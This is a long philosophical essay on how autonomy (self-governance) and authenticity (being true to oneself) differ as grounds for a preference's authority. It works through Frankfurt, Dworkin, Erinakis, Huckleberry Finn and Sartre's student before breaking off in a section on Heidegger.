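# Authenticity and autonomy as separate sources of a preference's authority

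## What governing oneself and being true to oneself mean

Philosophers usually give one of two reasons for taking a person's preference seriously. One is autonomy, or self-governance, which means that she reached the preference through her own reflection and nobody controlled or manipulated her into it. The other is authenticity, or being true to oneself, which means that the preference expresses who she really is. Most preferences that meet one condition also meet the other, and everyday speech hardly separates the two. But a preference about something as ordinary as changing jobs can meet one and not the other.

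A nurse who has worked on a hospital ward for fifteen years is offered a management post there. She goes through the pay, the hours and the pension, thinks it over for a week, hears nothing from her family except that it is up to her, and accepts. She plainly made this decision herself, and she would weigh the pension the same way again. But her friends doubt that the job is really her, and some evenings she does too. They are right, because she has cared about looking after sick people since her training, and the new job consists of rotas and budgets.

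### What it means for a preference to have authority

A preference has authority when it counts as representing the person, so that others have reason to respect it or to treat it as part of her good. This definition contains three claims, and one can be true of a preference without the others.

A preference can have authority as a demand that other people not interfere. The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall illustrates this in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (2006). When a small child refuses a healthy food, her parents may give the refusal little weight and consider only her welfare. When she visits in middle age, it is disrespectful for them to urge her to eat her broccoli over her protests, even if they are right that she would be better off eating it. She has the standing to demand that they leave the choice to her. Such a demand binds each person separately. Even if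 interfering with one person would shock somebody else out of interfering in the same way with a third, so that the total number of interferences stayed the same, the first person could still demand not to be interfered with.

A preference can also count towards the person's good. Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, assumes that a life is better, other things being equal, when the person's own values and choices have shaped it considerably. If so, people who care about her have a reason to help her satisfy her preference as well as a reason not to obstruct it. The difference between what people want and what benefits them weakens this claim. Darwall gives the example of an environmentalist who works tirelessly for results that will arrive long after her death. Her preference deserves respect, yet it is hard to believe that its success benefits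 her nearly as much as she cares about it.

A preference may also have a claim to count as the person's answer when her desires conflict. A smoker who is trying to stop wants a cigarette and also wants to be rid of that desire. If a friend offers her a cigarette, both desires are hers in the sense that she has them, but the friend has to treat one of them as her answer.

The Greek philosopher Nikos Erinakis holds in *Authenticity vs. Autonomy* that autonomy belongs to the right and others ought to respect it, while authenticity belongs to the good and others ought to promote it. This fits the nurse well, since nobody may stop her from taking the post, but a friend may still urge her to think about what she is leaving. It settles less about the divided smoker, because autonomy and authenticity are competing explanations of why one of her desires counts as her answer and the other as an intruder.

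### Self-given law

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and it first described city-states that governed themselves. Immanuel Kant brought it into ethics in 1785, defining autonomy of the will as "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself". His argument is roughly as follows. Anyone who acts for reasons has to think of herself as free. Freedom means that nothing outside her will determines what she does, but she still needs a law to guide her decisions, since without one she would have no basis for deciding. So the law must come from her own will. Because it can't depend on her desires or her particular situation, it has to be a law for everyone, so she must act only on principles that she could will all people to follow.

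Kant's autonomy therefore has nothing to do with personal taste. The law leaves out contingent facts such as the nurse's fondness for her patients. Most current writers mean something looser, called personal autonomy, which applies to careers and marriages as much as to moral duty. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is its main ancestor, although Mill never used the word there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes personal autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by motives that one takes as one's own, free of manipulative or distorting forces. The standard cannot be too high, because autonomy protects people from paternalism, and a standard that most healthy adults failed would leave most of them unprotected. Autonomy in this sense is deciding and acting by one's own reflection, free of control or manipulation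 by others.

### From sincerity to authenticity

Authenticity has a different history, having replaced an older virtue, sincerity. A sincere person, in the early modern sense, honestly tried to meet the expectations of his position and did not pretend to be other than he ought to be. Being true to oneself was part of this, as a means of being honest with others. In *Hamlet*, Polonius advises his son to be true to himself because he then cannot be false to anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014) follows the critic Lionel Trilling in tracing how, over the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, people came to think of themselves less as holders of places in a social order and more as individuals with private inner lives, after which sincerity began to look like obedience.

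In 1807 G. W. F. Hegel mocked the ideal of sincerity as "the heroism of dumb service". His example was Denis Diderot's dialogue *Rameau's Nephew*, in which a respectable narrator who accepts the prevailing order talks with a sponger who despises it but still longs for a better place in it. Hegel thought the nephew, though at odds with himself, was closer to independence than the honest narrator, who has simply absorbed what his society expects. This reversal led to the idea of being true to oneself for its own sake, regardless of what others think.

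Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that guidance for life should come from within. Since not every impulse or wish is a guide, a person has to distinguish those at her core from those at the edge. Rousseau considered it self-betrayal to act from the edge while denying the core, and he thought a competitive society makes this hard to avoid because it keeps everyone busy playing parts. Johann Gottfried Herder, a generation younger, added that the core differs from person to person, so each has a measure of his own, whereas Kant's law is the same for everyone.

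Authenticity in the modern sense is having motives and acting in ways that express who one really is. The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams described it as the idea that "some things are in some sense really you" and others are not. A person's true self, or deep self, is the part of her that is really her in this sense, as opposed to what is superficial or imposed.

In *Authenticity and Self-Knowledge*, Feldman and Hazlett question the phrase "true self". They consider a smoker of whom people say that she doesn't "really" want to smoke, and argue that it is plainer to say that she wants to smoke but thinks it would be better for her if she didn't. Her "true self" here means a better self, which is no guide to whether she is being true to the self she has. This is a good objection to that use of the phrase, but it has less force against the nurse, because she has wanted to care for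 the sick for years and nobody needs to imagine an improved version of her to find that desire.

### Frankfurt's addicts

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a famous analysis of the smoker's predicament in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He set out to say what distinguishes persons from other creatures that have desires, and his analysis gave later writers on autonomy most of their vocabulary. First-order desires are desires to do or not do something, and second-order desires are desires about one's own desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, while having no wish to take it. The important kind of second-order desire is the wish that a particular desire should be the one that moves a person to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he calls the desire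 that does move someone to act her will. So a person can have, or fail to have, the will she wants.

Frankfurt then imagines addicts whose bodies crave the same drug equally and who all inevitably take it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to win. By siding with that desire, he makes it "more truly his own" and withdraws from the craving, which is why he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug. The wanton addict has the same craving and may also have an aversion to the drug. He can be clever about obtaining his supply, but he never thinks to care which of his desires prevails, so he has no stake in the outcome. Frankfurt also counts small children and animals as wantons.

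Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew the craving if it began to fade. His will is not free, since the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, because the craving also moves him for a second reason, which is that he wants it to.

On this view, a desire gets its authority from reflective endorsement, the person's approval of her own desire after thinking about it, and not from its strength. The view is attractive but has two well-known weaknesses. The first is that it doesn't explain why a desire about a desire should outrank the desire itself. If a second-order desire needs the support of a third-order desire, the series never ends. Frankfurt replies that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that no question about higher levels remains. That stops the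 regress, but it does not show that she has identified with the right desire. The second weakness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on autonomy points out, is that reflection is often rationalisation and self-deception, and an oppressive upbringing can shape it as thoroughly as it shapes first-order desires.

The other weak spot in Frankfurt's account is how it treats the history of a preference. In a footnote, he supposes that someone has deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, and says that both people may then be fully responsible for the drug-taking. But being responsible is different from governing oneself, and a reader may well think that an addict is not governing himself at all if someone else produced his contentment with the addiction.

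### Authenticity plus independence

Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, built that thought into a definition. In the abstract of *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) says that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and assimilates them to herself, and that the process of identifying must itself meet certain constraints. The version that later writers quote most defines autonomy as authenticity plus procedural independence. According to Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, a thesis that tests Dworkin's account against two novels, this "full formula" requires that one identifies with one's desires (authenticity) and that nothing has influenced the identification in a way that makes it alien to the person (procedural independence). If a dealer has conditioned the willing addict to love his habit, the addict meets the first condition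 but not the second, so he is not autonomous, which seems right.

By 1988 Dworkin had weakened the authenticity condition to require only the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's motives and to change them if not, rather than actual identification. His reason was that brainwashing damages the ability to accept or reject motives, rather than any particular acceptance. Samantha Vice objects that somebody could then have every reflective skill, never get to use any of them, and still count as autonomous. She is surely right that this is odd in a theory about the quality of whole lives. She also thinks that the full formula counts too many people as autonomous. Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, identifies wholeheartedly with the values of his profession. On her reading he satisfies both conditions, yet she thinks he clearly does not govern his own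 life. Her explanation is that some values prevent self-government by their content, however a person comes to hold them.

"Authenticity" in Dworkin's formula means endorsement, and that choice of word conceals a disagreement about how the notions relate. Erinakis sorts the main theories into three groups:

- Some treat authenticity as both necessary and sufficient for autonomy, which in effect makes them the same thing. He puts Frankfurt here, along with John Christman, whose theory looks to how a person came by her desires. Placing Christman here is contentious, since he officially distinguishes authenticity from competence; Erinakis thinks that the distinction collapses in the end.
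- Others make authenticity one condition of autonomy among several. This group includes Dworkin and Alfred Mele, and Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, belongs to it too, with an argument that having authentic values, free of coercion and manipulation in their history, is a precondition for exercising autonomy.
- James Stacey Taylor holds that authenticity is neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy. Erinakis himself and Marina Oshana, who argues that a person need not endorse the central features of her identity in order to govern herself, also pull the notions apart.

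Theorists divide like this partly because "self-government" is ambiguous. Evanston (2023), in *Perpetual Openness*, distinguishes between governing from the self and governing the self. If self-government means acting from a self one already has, then acting on a desire counts as self-government only if the desire belongs to that self, so authenticity is part of the definition. If it means deciding what one's self will be, then even one's deepest inclinations simply turned up, as much outside one's control as the century of one's birth, and being faithful to them does not prove that one is in charge. For Evanston, authenticity aims at fulfilment and self-expression, while autonomy aims at control.

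### A life one governs that does not fit

Frankfurt and Dworkin would both count the nurse as autonomous. She wanted the post for the pension, on reflection she approves of being motivated by a pension, and nobody tricked her into it. If authenticity requires only endorsement, her friends have no grounds for calling her choice inauthentic.

Alessandro Ferrara, an Italian philosopher who came to the subject through Rousseau, thinks they do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, some motives and commitments are so basic to a person's identity that overriding them would break up the self that does the reflecting. He thinks those commitments should sometimes outweigh the verdict of even careful rational reflection. In Rousseau's novel *The New Heloise*, for example, Julie gives up the man she loves, marries as her father wants, and keeps the duties of that marriage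 for years out of conviction, but admits as she is dying that she never stopped loving him.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor holds that values from outside a person can be her own, but only if they resonate with her particular way of seeing things. He thinks we need a "language of personal resonance" to describe this, which talk of self-given law does not supply. A person may choose her principles freely and follow them faithfully, yet find that they do not resonate with her, so she can govern her life without it expressing who she is.

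A defender of autonomy can reply that a competent deliberator would have noticed how much the ward meant to her and weighed it, so the nurse merely reflected badly. Sometimes that will be true, but Ferrara's point covers the case in which she did notice and weigh it, and the pension still outweighed it. The more serious worry is that what resonates with someone may not be good. After Nietzsche and Freud, few people assume that whatever lies deepest in us is kind, and cruelty can resonate as well as compassion can. That gives others a reason not to promote everything that resonates with someone, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that what resonates with her is more her own than what does not.

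If authenticity is more than endorsement, there has to be a self for the person to be true to, and people disagree about where that self comes from. On the self-discovery view, the true self already exists, and being authentic means finding it and living by it. On the self-creation view, which owes most to Martin Heidegger and Jean-Paul Sartre, no self exists in advance, and being authentic means making oneself through choices one accepts as one's own.

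In making her decision, the nurse may both govern herself and be true to herself, do only one of these, or do neither. Anyone who treats the two notions as the same has to explain away the two cases in which she does only one. Dworkin thinks that a manipulated person can still identify with her motives, so he has to explain away only the case in which the nurse governs herself without being true to herself. He would do so by classing her with the nurse who stays, because she endorses her motive.

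| | Autonomous | Authentic |
|---|---|---|
| She weighs the offer, concludes that she belongs with patients, and stays on the ward. | Yes | Yes |
| She weighs the offer and takes the post for the pension, although what she cares about most is on the ward. | Yes | No |
| Still confused after an anaesthetic, she turns the offer down without taking in its terms, because she can't leave her patients. | No | Yes |
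| Her manager tells her, falsely, that the ward is closing, and she takes the post out of fear for her income. | No | No |

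## Huckleberry Finn and the cautious novelist: one notion without the other

The nurse is an invented example, which an author can adjust until it fits. Philosophers who want to distinguish autonomy from authenticity more often use Huckleberry Finn, because Mark Twain was not trying to illustrate either notion.

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck runs away from an abusive home and travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is running away from slavery. In chapter 16 they come close to the place where Jim will be legally free. It strikes Huck for the first time that he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. Jim talks about buying his wife and children out of slavery, or stealing them if he can't buy them, and Huck is horrified. He resolves to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once feels "light as a feather". As he sets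 off, Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Then Huck meets two men hunting for runaway slaves, who ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. He tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out, and says the man is white.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, which brought the episode into philosophy, points out that Huck has principles and arguments for reporting Jim but none for protecting him. Huck reasons that Miss Watson has done nothing to deserve losing Jim, and that Jim's children belong to a man Huck doesn't even know. Only his feelings move him to protect Jim. Jim's words "take the tuck all out of" him, and when Jim praises him for keeping his promise, he "just felt sick". The promise gives him no reason to protect Jim, since promises to slaves probably don't count in the morality he has learned. Bennett describes this as a conflict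 between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins because Huck's will is weak.

### Huck's failure by his own lights

Suppose that governing oneself means acting on the desire one endorses after thinking about it, as Frankfurt held. Huck wants to report Jim and also wants to shield him. He thinks about it as honestly as he can, concludes that he ought to report Jim, and resolves to do it. He wants the desire to report Jim to win, but the desire to shield him wins instead, and Huck lies to the slave hunters. He is then like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who sides with abstaining and takes the drug anyway, so it seems that a force other than his own will moved him to lie. Huck would agree, since he says that he "warn't man enough" and hadn't "the spunk of a rabbit".

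Most readers will resist comparing Huck's reluctance to turn Jim in with an addict's craving, because the reluctance is about Jim and has grown as Huck got to know him, while the craving has nothing to do with what the addict has learned about anyone. But the distinction between first-order and second-order desires doesn't capture that difference. If reflective endorsement is all that makes a desire one's own, then Huck's finest moment, when he protects Jim, counts as a lapse.

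### The whole self

Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgement. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call it inverse akrasia when the judgement was wrong and the act was right. They use Huck to argue against theories that identify a person's "real self" with one part of her, usually her reflective reason or her higher-order desires. They instead ask how well the beliefs and desires behind an action are integrated into her whole personality, which depends on how deep they are and how little they conflict with her other deep beliefs and desires. No faculty is privileged, so a feeling can represent a person as well as a judgement can.

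Huck's attachment to Jim does well on this test. He promised not to betray Jim, knowing that people would despise him as an abolitionist for it, and he has apologised to him, which is unthinkable for a white boy in his society. His belief in slave-owning came from his neighbours, and he has never examined it. Its being false doesn't make it shallow, because it connects with his honesty and gratitude, which he takes seriously. But there is better evidence that his attachment to Jim is deep. Back on the raft, Huck works out that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and decides to stop bothering about right and wrong. He can't keep both his friend and his morality, so he gives up his morality. The act he describes as a collapse therefore represents him better than the resolution it broke, and Arpaly and Schroeder see in it a boy "with his heart in the right place".

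That verdict depends on Huck's motive. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly argues that if Huck were merely squeamish, and reacted to Jim as people react to animals with big eyes, he would not be acting for reasons at all and would have done good by accident. She attributes this reading to Bennett. On her own reading, Huck keeps noticing that Jim shares his language, ignorance and superstitions, and gradually forms the impression that Jim is a person like himself. He never reflects on this impression, so he never comes to believe that helping Jim is right. She calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge". Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, draws a consequence for autonomy. If Arpaly is right, a person can deserve moral credit for acting on motives that she wishes did not move her.

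The whole-self test can also be applied to someone less likeable than Huck. White (2015), in *Autonomy and Authenticity as Ideals of Agency*, describes William, who believes that he should treat his friends and family well but mostly belittles them. If his contempt is older than his ideals and better connected to the rest of him, then by this test he is most himself when he belittles them. Arpaly and Schroeder can accept this, because neither depth nor lack of conflict has anything to do with goodness. But readers who were quick to find the real Huck in his kindness may hesitate over William, which suggests that their judgment of Huck rested partly on their approval of what he did.

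### Did Huck think he was doing wrong?

The case also has a textual problem. About ten years after publishing the novel, Twain revised the passage for a reading tour. In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton finds that in the revised version Huck "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong" as he paddles off. He also says that he "just let go and give up", and only after this that he has got to go through with it. On this evidence, Huck by then has no judgement about what is best, so he does not act against one. Twain described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Holton infers that Huck already half recognises the promptings of his heart as moral, because otherwise his conscience could not also have threatened to torment him for giving Jim up.

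Arpaly replies that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly, since it requires only that such a boy be possible. Holton doubts that such boys are common, because people like to think well of themselves and so will usually notice when they are acting for good reasons. He also thinks that sympathy produces moral belief immediately and unprompted, much as sight produces belief about what is there. One can override it, as one can discount a visual illusion, but then one feels torn.

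Holton's reading makes the example less neat. On that reading, Huck is confused and isn't defying a settled judgement, so he is no longer a pure case of feeling overriding judgement. But he isn't governing himself by reflection either, since he has given up on working out what to do. His loyalty to Jim still represents where he stands, even though his deliberation at that moment doesn't.

Erinakis (2023), in *Why authenticity precedes autonomy*, discusses a case of Frankfurt's that avoids the dispute over Twain. A mother believes that it would be best to give up her child for adoption but finds that she cannot go through with it. The American philosopher Gary Watson regards this as a kind of defeat, and thinks she would have kept a certain integrity as the author of her actions if she had given the child up. Frankfurt thinks that it may be a liberation. Erinakis holds that she would have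 acted inauthentically by overcoming her reluctance, however good her reasons. The case does not require us to suppose that her judgement was wicked or that a corrupt society had instilled it. It might even have been correct, so we are less likely to mistake the better motive for the one that is more her own.

### The novelist who holds back

Erinakis also gives examples of autonomy without authenticity. In his main one, a writer has an idea for a uniquely original novel and the ability to write it. Her family and friends appear throughout the story, and she freely decides while writing to leave out details and change the form so as not to hurt them. He concludes that she has autonomously repressed her authenticity. Another of his characters decides, after rational deliberation, to follow the latest fashion trends blindly. She is competent to sign contracts and make the large decisions of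 her life, and others respect her choices. But Erinakis thinks her life goes very badly in terms of owning her attitudes, and he suggests that most adults are in a similar position.

Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, imagines a boy otherwise identical to Huck who overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in, as Huck had resolved to do. This boy follows his considered judgement but acts against what he most deeply cares about. Rudy-Hiller distinguishes accepting a norm, which ties it to something one cares about, from being in the grip of a norm, which means being moved by it only through habit or social pressure. For example, someone who has kept kosher since childhood may discover that the rules mean nothing to her. The obedient Huck is in the grip of Missouri's property rules in the same way. Rudy-Hiller argues that we would still blame him, so a person can be answerable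 for a decision that does not express who he is.

The American philosopher Marina Oshana gives a reason to expect many such splits. A person may be unable to endorse some features that are central to her identity and that she cannot shed. Race is a clear example in a racist society, which attaches expectations to it. A woman's racial identity may shape how everyone treats her and how she sees herself, and she may reject much of what it involves. If autonomy required her to endorse every central part of herself, this alienation would mean that she did not govern her own life. Oshana thinks this is wrong, because the woman can still choose her work, her friends and her politics and have real control over how she lives. This is a strong argument against defining autonomy by endorsement. It is a weaker argument that the woman is inauthentic in the fuller sense, since refusing a role that others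 wrote for her may itself express who she is.

### Authenticity as creativity

Manipulation can corrupt reflection itself, so Erinakis needs a test of authenticity that doesn't rely on reflection, and he bases it on creativity. He defines a creative process as one, conscious or unconscious, that tends to produce ideas new to both the person and her social environment by exploring or transforming a body of knowledge. The person must also be sensitive to the value of those ideas. An attitude is authentic if it arises from such a process, or directly from an attitude that was already authentic.

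The second half of that definition is needed because wanting to hug someone is hardly an original idea, yet Erinakis counts the wish as authentic if it flows from an authentic love. But the same reasoning applies to his novelist. If her love for her family is authentic, then her wish not to hurt them arises directly from it, and the softened book is as authentic as the hug. In his 2023 paper he says something close to this about Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter or lose the war against Troy. If the king's love and his ambition are equally authentic, then he is authentic whichever he acts on, though he has to sacrifice part of himself. The novelist seems to be in a similar position, since she has given up one thing that was hers for the sake of another. To make her inauthentic, we would have to add that she softened the book because she felt that was what daughters are supposed to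 do.

The demand for novelty raises a different difficulty. Millions of people love their children, their religion or their home town in much the same way as their neighbours do, and these attachments are often the last they would give up. Yet Erinakis holds that an attitude adopted unchanged from outside can never be authentic, however sincerely a person endorses it. He can soften this by saying, as he does of love, that each instance is unique. But if ordinary love for a child is novel enough to be authentic, it is hard to see why delight in this season's coats is not.

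Huck's view of Jim is new to him and to everyone around him, and he reached it without noticing, so it meets most of Erinakis's definition. But the definition also requires him to be sensitive to the view's value, and he thinks the view is a weakness. Unless some unacknowledged feeling for its value is enough, the definition excludes one of the best examples of authenticity without reflection, which is the kind of case Erinakis designed it to capture.

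Erinakis also concedes that an authentic work need not express its maker. He counts music composed through mathematical formulas, by Karlheinz Stockhausen and Iannis Xenakis among others, as authentic if the composer directs the outcome creatively. This changes the topic from authenticity to originality. Being true to oneself was supposed to be about the fit between a person and what she does, and a piece of music can meet his criterion without any such fit. Besides, if outside influence can corrupt reflection, it can presumably corrupt imagination too, and then creativity needs vetting as much as reasoning does.

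Erinakis's negative argument is better than his positive one. In Eugène Ionesco's play *Rhinoceros*, the inhabitants of a French town turn into rhinoceroses, and Bérenger, the last man left, refuses to join them. He has no argument for refusing, and even says that he wants to change and can't. Erinakis takes this as an authentic stand made without reflection, and one can accept that without supposing that Bérenger was being creative.

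### Respecting and promoting

Erinakis's division between a right to respect and a good to promote does not depend on the creativity test, and it applies to the novelist as well as to the nurse. The novelist's editor has to print the version she sends him, but he is free to argue for the one she cut. Erinakis also puts respect first and holds that nobody may override a competent adult for her own good.

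Under this ranking, authenticity has its largest role when a person lacks competence. Erinakis says that Vincent van Gogh, because of his mental illness, probably could not have given valid consent to a legal document, but was highly creative and so competent for authenticity. He also imagines a mentally ill girl who composes an obscure, odd melody and wants to keep playing it, though her doctors repeatedly warn that it makes her worse. She is not competent to decide about this, but the melody harms nobody else and gives her pleasure and peace. Erinakis argues that her best interests include an interest in authenticity, which may outweigh her other interests, so the doctors should consider letting her play but step in if playing threatens her capacity to go on being creative.

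A doctor who had never heard of authenticity would still take the girl's pleasure into account. Authenticity adds a reason not to swap her melody for another harmless tune that soothes her equally well. That seems a substantial gain for anybody who makes decisions on behalf of others.

The division helps less in Huck's case. Jim's freedom is at stake, so nobody has a duty to Huck to let him report Jim, and Erinakis allows interference to protect another person's autonomy. The division also doesn't show which of Huck's two desires is his own answer, just as it didn't for the divided smoker.

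### A richer autonomy or a thinner self

In *'A life of our own'*, Iftode, Zorilă and colleagues (2023) make a more modest claim than Erinakis. They agree that some kinds of authenticity can be a condition of autonomous decision. But they argue that treating authenticity only as such a condition leaves out other features of the ideal, which people still value when they try to understand themselves. According to the University of Bucharest's announcement, the paper continues the group's earlier work against a habit in bioethics of treating authenticity as only a requirement for autonomy. Part of the argument is historical, since the two ideals developed separately. Part of it rests on cases in which people seem to choose authenticity over autonomy, or make it plain that what is most their own is not what they rationally endorse. Medicine has painful examples, such as the patient whose brain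 implant lets him move but makes him manic.

The history suggests that authenticity and autonomy are distinct, but it can't settle the matter, because ideals with separate origins might still need a single account. The cases are stronger evidence, and a defender of a single notion can answer them in two ways. She can say that autonomy involves more than reflective endorsement, so that the person who seemed authentic but not autonomous was autonomous after all. Or she can say that the critic's conception of the self is too narrow, so that the person who seemed autonomous but inauthentic was expressing a part of herself that it omits.

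A richer notion of autonomy adds Hyun's requirement that a person's values have a clean history. Twain recalled that in his Missouri boyhood nobody spoke against slavery and preachers taught that God approved of it. If that amounts to manipulation, Huck's belief that he ought to report Jim was never authentically his, and he would not have governed himself by acting on it. His affection for Jim has a clean history, so perhaps he governed himself by acting on that.

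Only the first half of this is convincing, and it also rules out the obedient Huck as an example of autonomy without authenticity. Bennett compares Huck with the poet Wilfred Owen, whom the First World War turned from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. Owen let his horror at a gas attack bear on the principle that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country, and he gave up the principle. Huck never revises a principle in this way. It doesn't occur to him that a person can't be owned, and he rejects morality as a whole because he can't imagine changing its content. Owen has the richer autonomy, in which feeling corrects judgement and the person then lives by the result. Crediting Huck with it too would mean calling any act autonomous if it comes from a deep and untainted attachment, which is just authenticity.

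White uses "autonomy" and "authenticity" in nearly the opposite of their usual senses but still distinguishes two notions, which suggests that the distinction is not just a matter of words. For White, autonomy is acting in conformity with one's practical identity, and authenticity is taking ownership of that identity and responsibility for it. Huck is then roughly autonomous, since he acts as Jim's friend, but inauthentic, since he disowns what he did.

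Frankfurt's mother is also a counterexample to the reply, and a clearer one, because her judgement may have a good history. Her considered view conflicts with her deepest attachment, and she acts on the attachment. The girl with the melody is another counterexample, as long as the melody matters to her in the way Erinakis supposes. Nobody can call her autonomous, even on a richer account of autonomy, without ignoring that she cannot weigh what she loses by playing.

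Van Gogh is a poor example by comparison. Competence varies by task, and a man unfit to sign a contract might have been fully in command of his painting. His letters to his brother Theo discuss colour and composition at length and with great care, which looks like self-government in the part of his life where he was most himself.

The thinner-self reply handles the case of the novelist, whose love for her family is as much her own as her book is. It probably handles the fashion follower too, since Erinakis says only that she is not creative, and many uncreative people know what they like. If she loves the company and the ease of dressing as others do, following fashion expresses her. If it bores her and she does it because she can't think what else to do, her decision is free but doesn't express her, like the nurse's decision to take the management post for the pension.

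## Sartre's student: is a true self found or made?

Huck's feeling for Jim and the nurse's feeling for her patients existed before either had to decide anything, so it makes sense to ask whether their decisions expressed those feelings. The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre denied that a feeling can guide a decision in this way. His best-known example is a young man who hoped his feelings could guide him.

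In his lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) describes a pupil who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The young man's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he badly wanted to avenge him. His parents had quarrelled, and his father leaned towards collaborating with the Germans. He lived alone with his mother and knew that she would fall into despair if he left. He could stay and help her to live, or try to reach England and join the Free French forces.

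Anything he did for his mother was sure to help her. Setting out for England might achieve nothing, since he could wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way, or arrive and spend the war filling in forms. But she was only one person, and the Free French were fighting for a nation. Sartre goes through the usual sources of guidance. Under Christian teaching, the student should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but he still has to decide which road is harder and whether his mother or his countrymen have the greater claim on his love. Under Kant's ethics, he should never treat people merely as means, but he risks treating the men who fight on his behalf that way if he stays, and his mother if he goes. So the student relied on his feelings. He would stay if he felt he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her, and otherwise he would go.

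### Looking for the deeper attachment

On the self-discovery view, this was the right idea, crudely put. There is already a fact about what the student cares about most deeply, and he has to find it. Following Rousseau, he should separate what lies at his core from what lies at the edge, rather than follow whichever pull is stronger on a given evening. He might ask whether he wants to fight out of grief for his brother or out of a taste for adventure that would fade after a month of office work, and whether he wants to stay out of love or out of fear of the journey.

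He could do all this honestly and still not get an answer. His love for his mother is the older attachment, but the wish to fight draws on his love for his brother and probably on shame about his father. The two motives may come out equal on Arpaly and Schroeder's test of how well a motive fits the whole person. A defender of self-discovery can accept a tie and say that either course would express him, or she can say that one attachment goes deeper although he can't tell which. Both replies are reasonable, but neither helps him choose.

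Sartre thinks the search itself is confused. The student wants to know whether he loves his mother enough to stay, but the only measure of his love is what he gives up for it. A man may say he loves a friend enough to sacrifice a certain sum of money for him, but he can't prove it until he has paid. Likewise, the student can know he loved his mother enough to stay only once he has stayed, so citing that love to justify staying is circular. People also form their feelings partly by acting on them, and Sartre borrows a remark from the writer André Gide that a feeling someone acts out is hard to tell apart from one he really has.

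The student can partly escape the circle, because past deeds count as evidence by Sartre's own standard, and he has presumably done a good deal for his mother already. But he can't learn from his past how the two attachments compare when he can keep only one, because he has never had to choose between them. Sartre is right that looking inward won't settle that comparison, but this shows only that the student can't know the answer in advance, not whether there is one.

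Sartre's stronger claim is that there is no answer to know. He holds that love exists only in deeds of love and that a person is the sum of what he does. He says it makes no sense to credit the playwright Racine with the ability to write another tragedy, since he didn't write one. This view is harsh on the nurse who took the management post. Her fifteen years on the ward are part of her, but in Sartre's terms a love of nursing that she no longer acts on is only an unfulfilled hope. The view is even harsher on people whom poverty or illness kept from doing what they cared about. Sartre expects this complaint and thinks that most people who make it are consoling themselves.

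He defends the claim by comparing a person with a paper-knife. A craftsman knows what a paper-knife is for before he makes one. Likewise, if God made human beings, he had an idea of what they were to be. Sartre, an atheist, concludes that a human being first exists and only later becomes something, through what he does. This conclusion is too hasty, because even if nobody designed human beings, a particular young man can have a definite character by twenty from his birth and upbringing, and a defender of self-discovery needs only that.

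Asking for advice didn't relieve the student of the choice either. Someone who consults a priest must first pick one who supports the Resistance or one who collaborates, so he already knows roughly what he will hear. The student had made the same kind of choice by coming to Sartre, who had only one answer for him: "You are free, therefore choose". A sign from heaven would not have settled the matter, because the student would still have had to interpret it. As a prisoner, Sartre had met a Jesuit who grew up poor and fatherless, was unlucky in love and failed his military examination. The man took all this as a sign that God meant him for the religious life. He could equally have concluded that he should become a carpenter or a revolutionary, so he was responsible for how he interpreted it.

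Sartre denies that this makes the choice a whim. The student can't get out of his situation, and if he puts off deciding, he has in effect decided to stay. Sartre compares him to a painter. Nobody can say beforehand which picture a painter ought to paint, but people can judge the picture once it exists.

### Kierkegaard and Heidegger

A century earlier, the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard had told people to "become what one is". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought of the self as a relation rather than an object with fixed attributes. A person finds herself with a certain body, past and set of circumstances, and gives them a meaning by how she lives. Passionate commitment to something outside herself, which for Kierkegaard was ultimately God, holds her life together. On this account the student would become somebody definite by giving himself to a cause or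 a person for years, and would be left in what Kierkegaard called despair if he drifted. Kierkegaard still left some room for discovery, though. Iftode (2019), in *Assessing Enhancement Technologies*, points out that for him a person moves away from herself only to return to the self she was destined to be.

Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) is the main source of the modern philosophical use of "authenticity". His term was *Eigentlichkeit*, built on the German word for "own", so "ownedness" would be a closer translation. He thought a person is always taking a stand on who she is through the roles she plays, mostly without reflecting on it. She gets these roles from a shared way of life that he called "the They", meaning people in general. A new teacher, for example, has to draw on existing ways of running a class. Her life is unowned if she only does what people generally do and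 never takes on her choices as her own.

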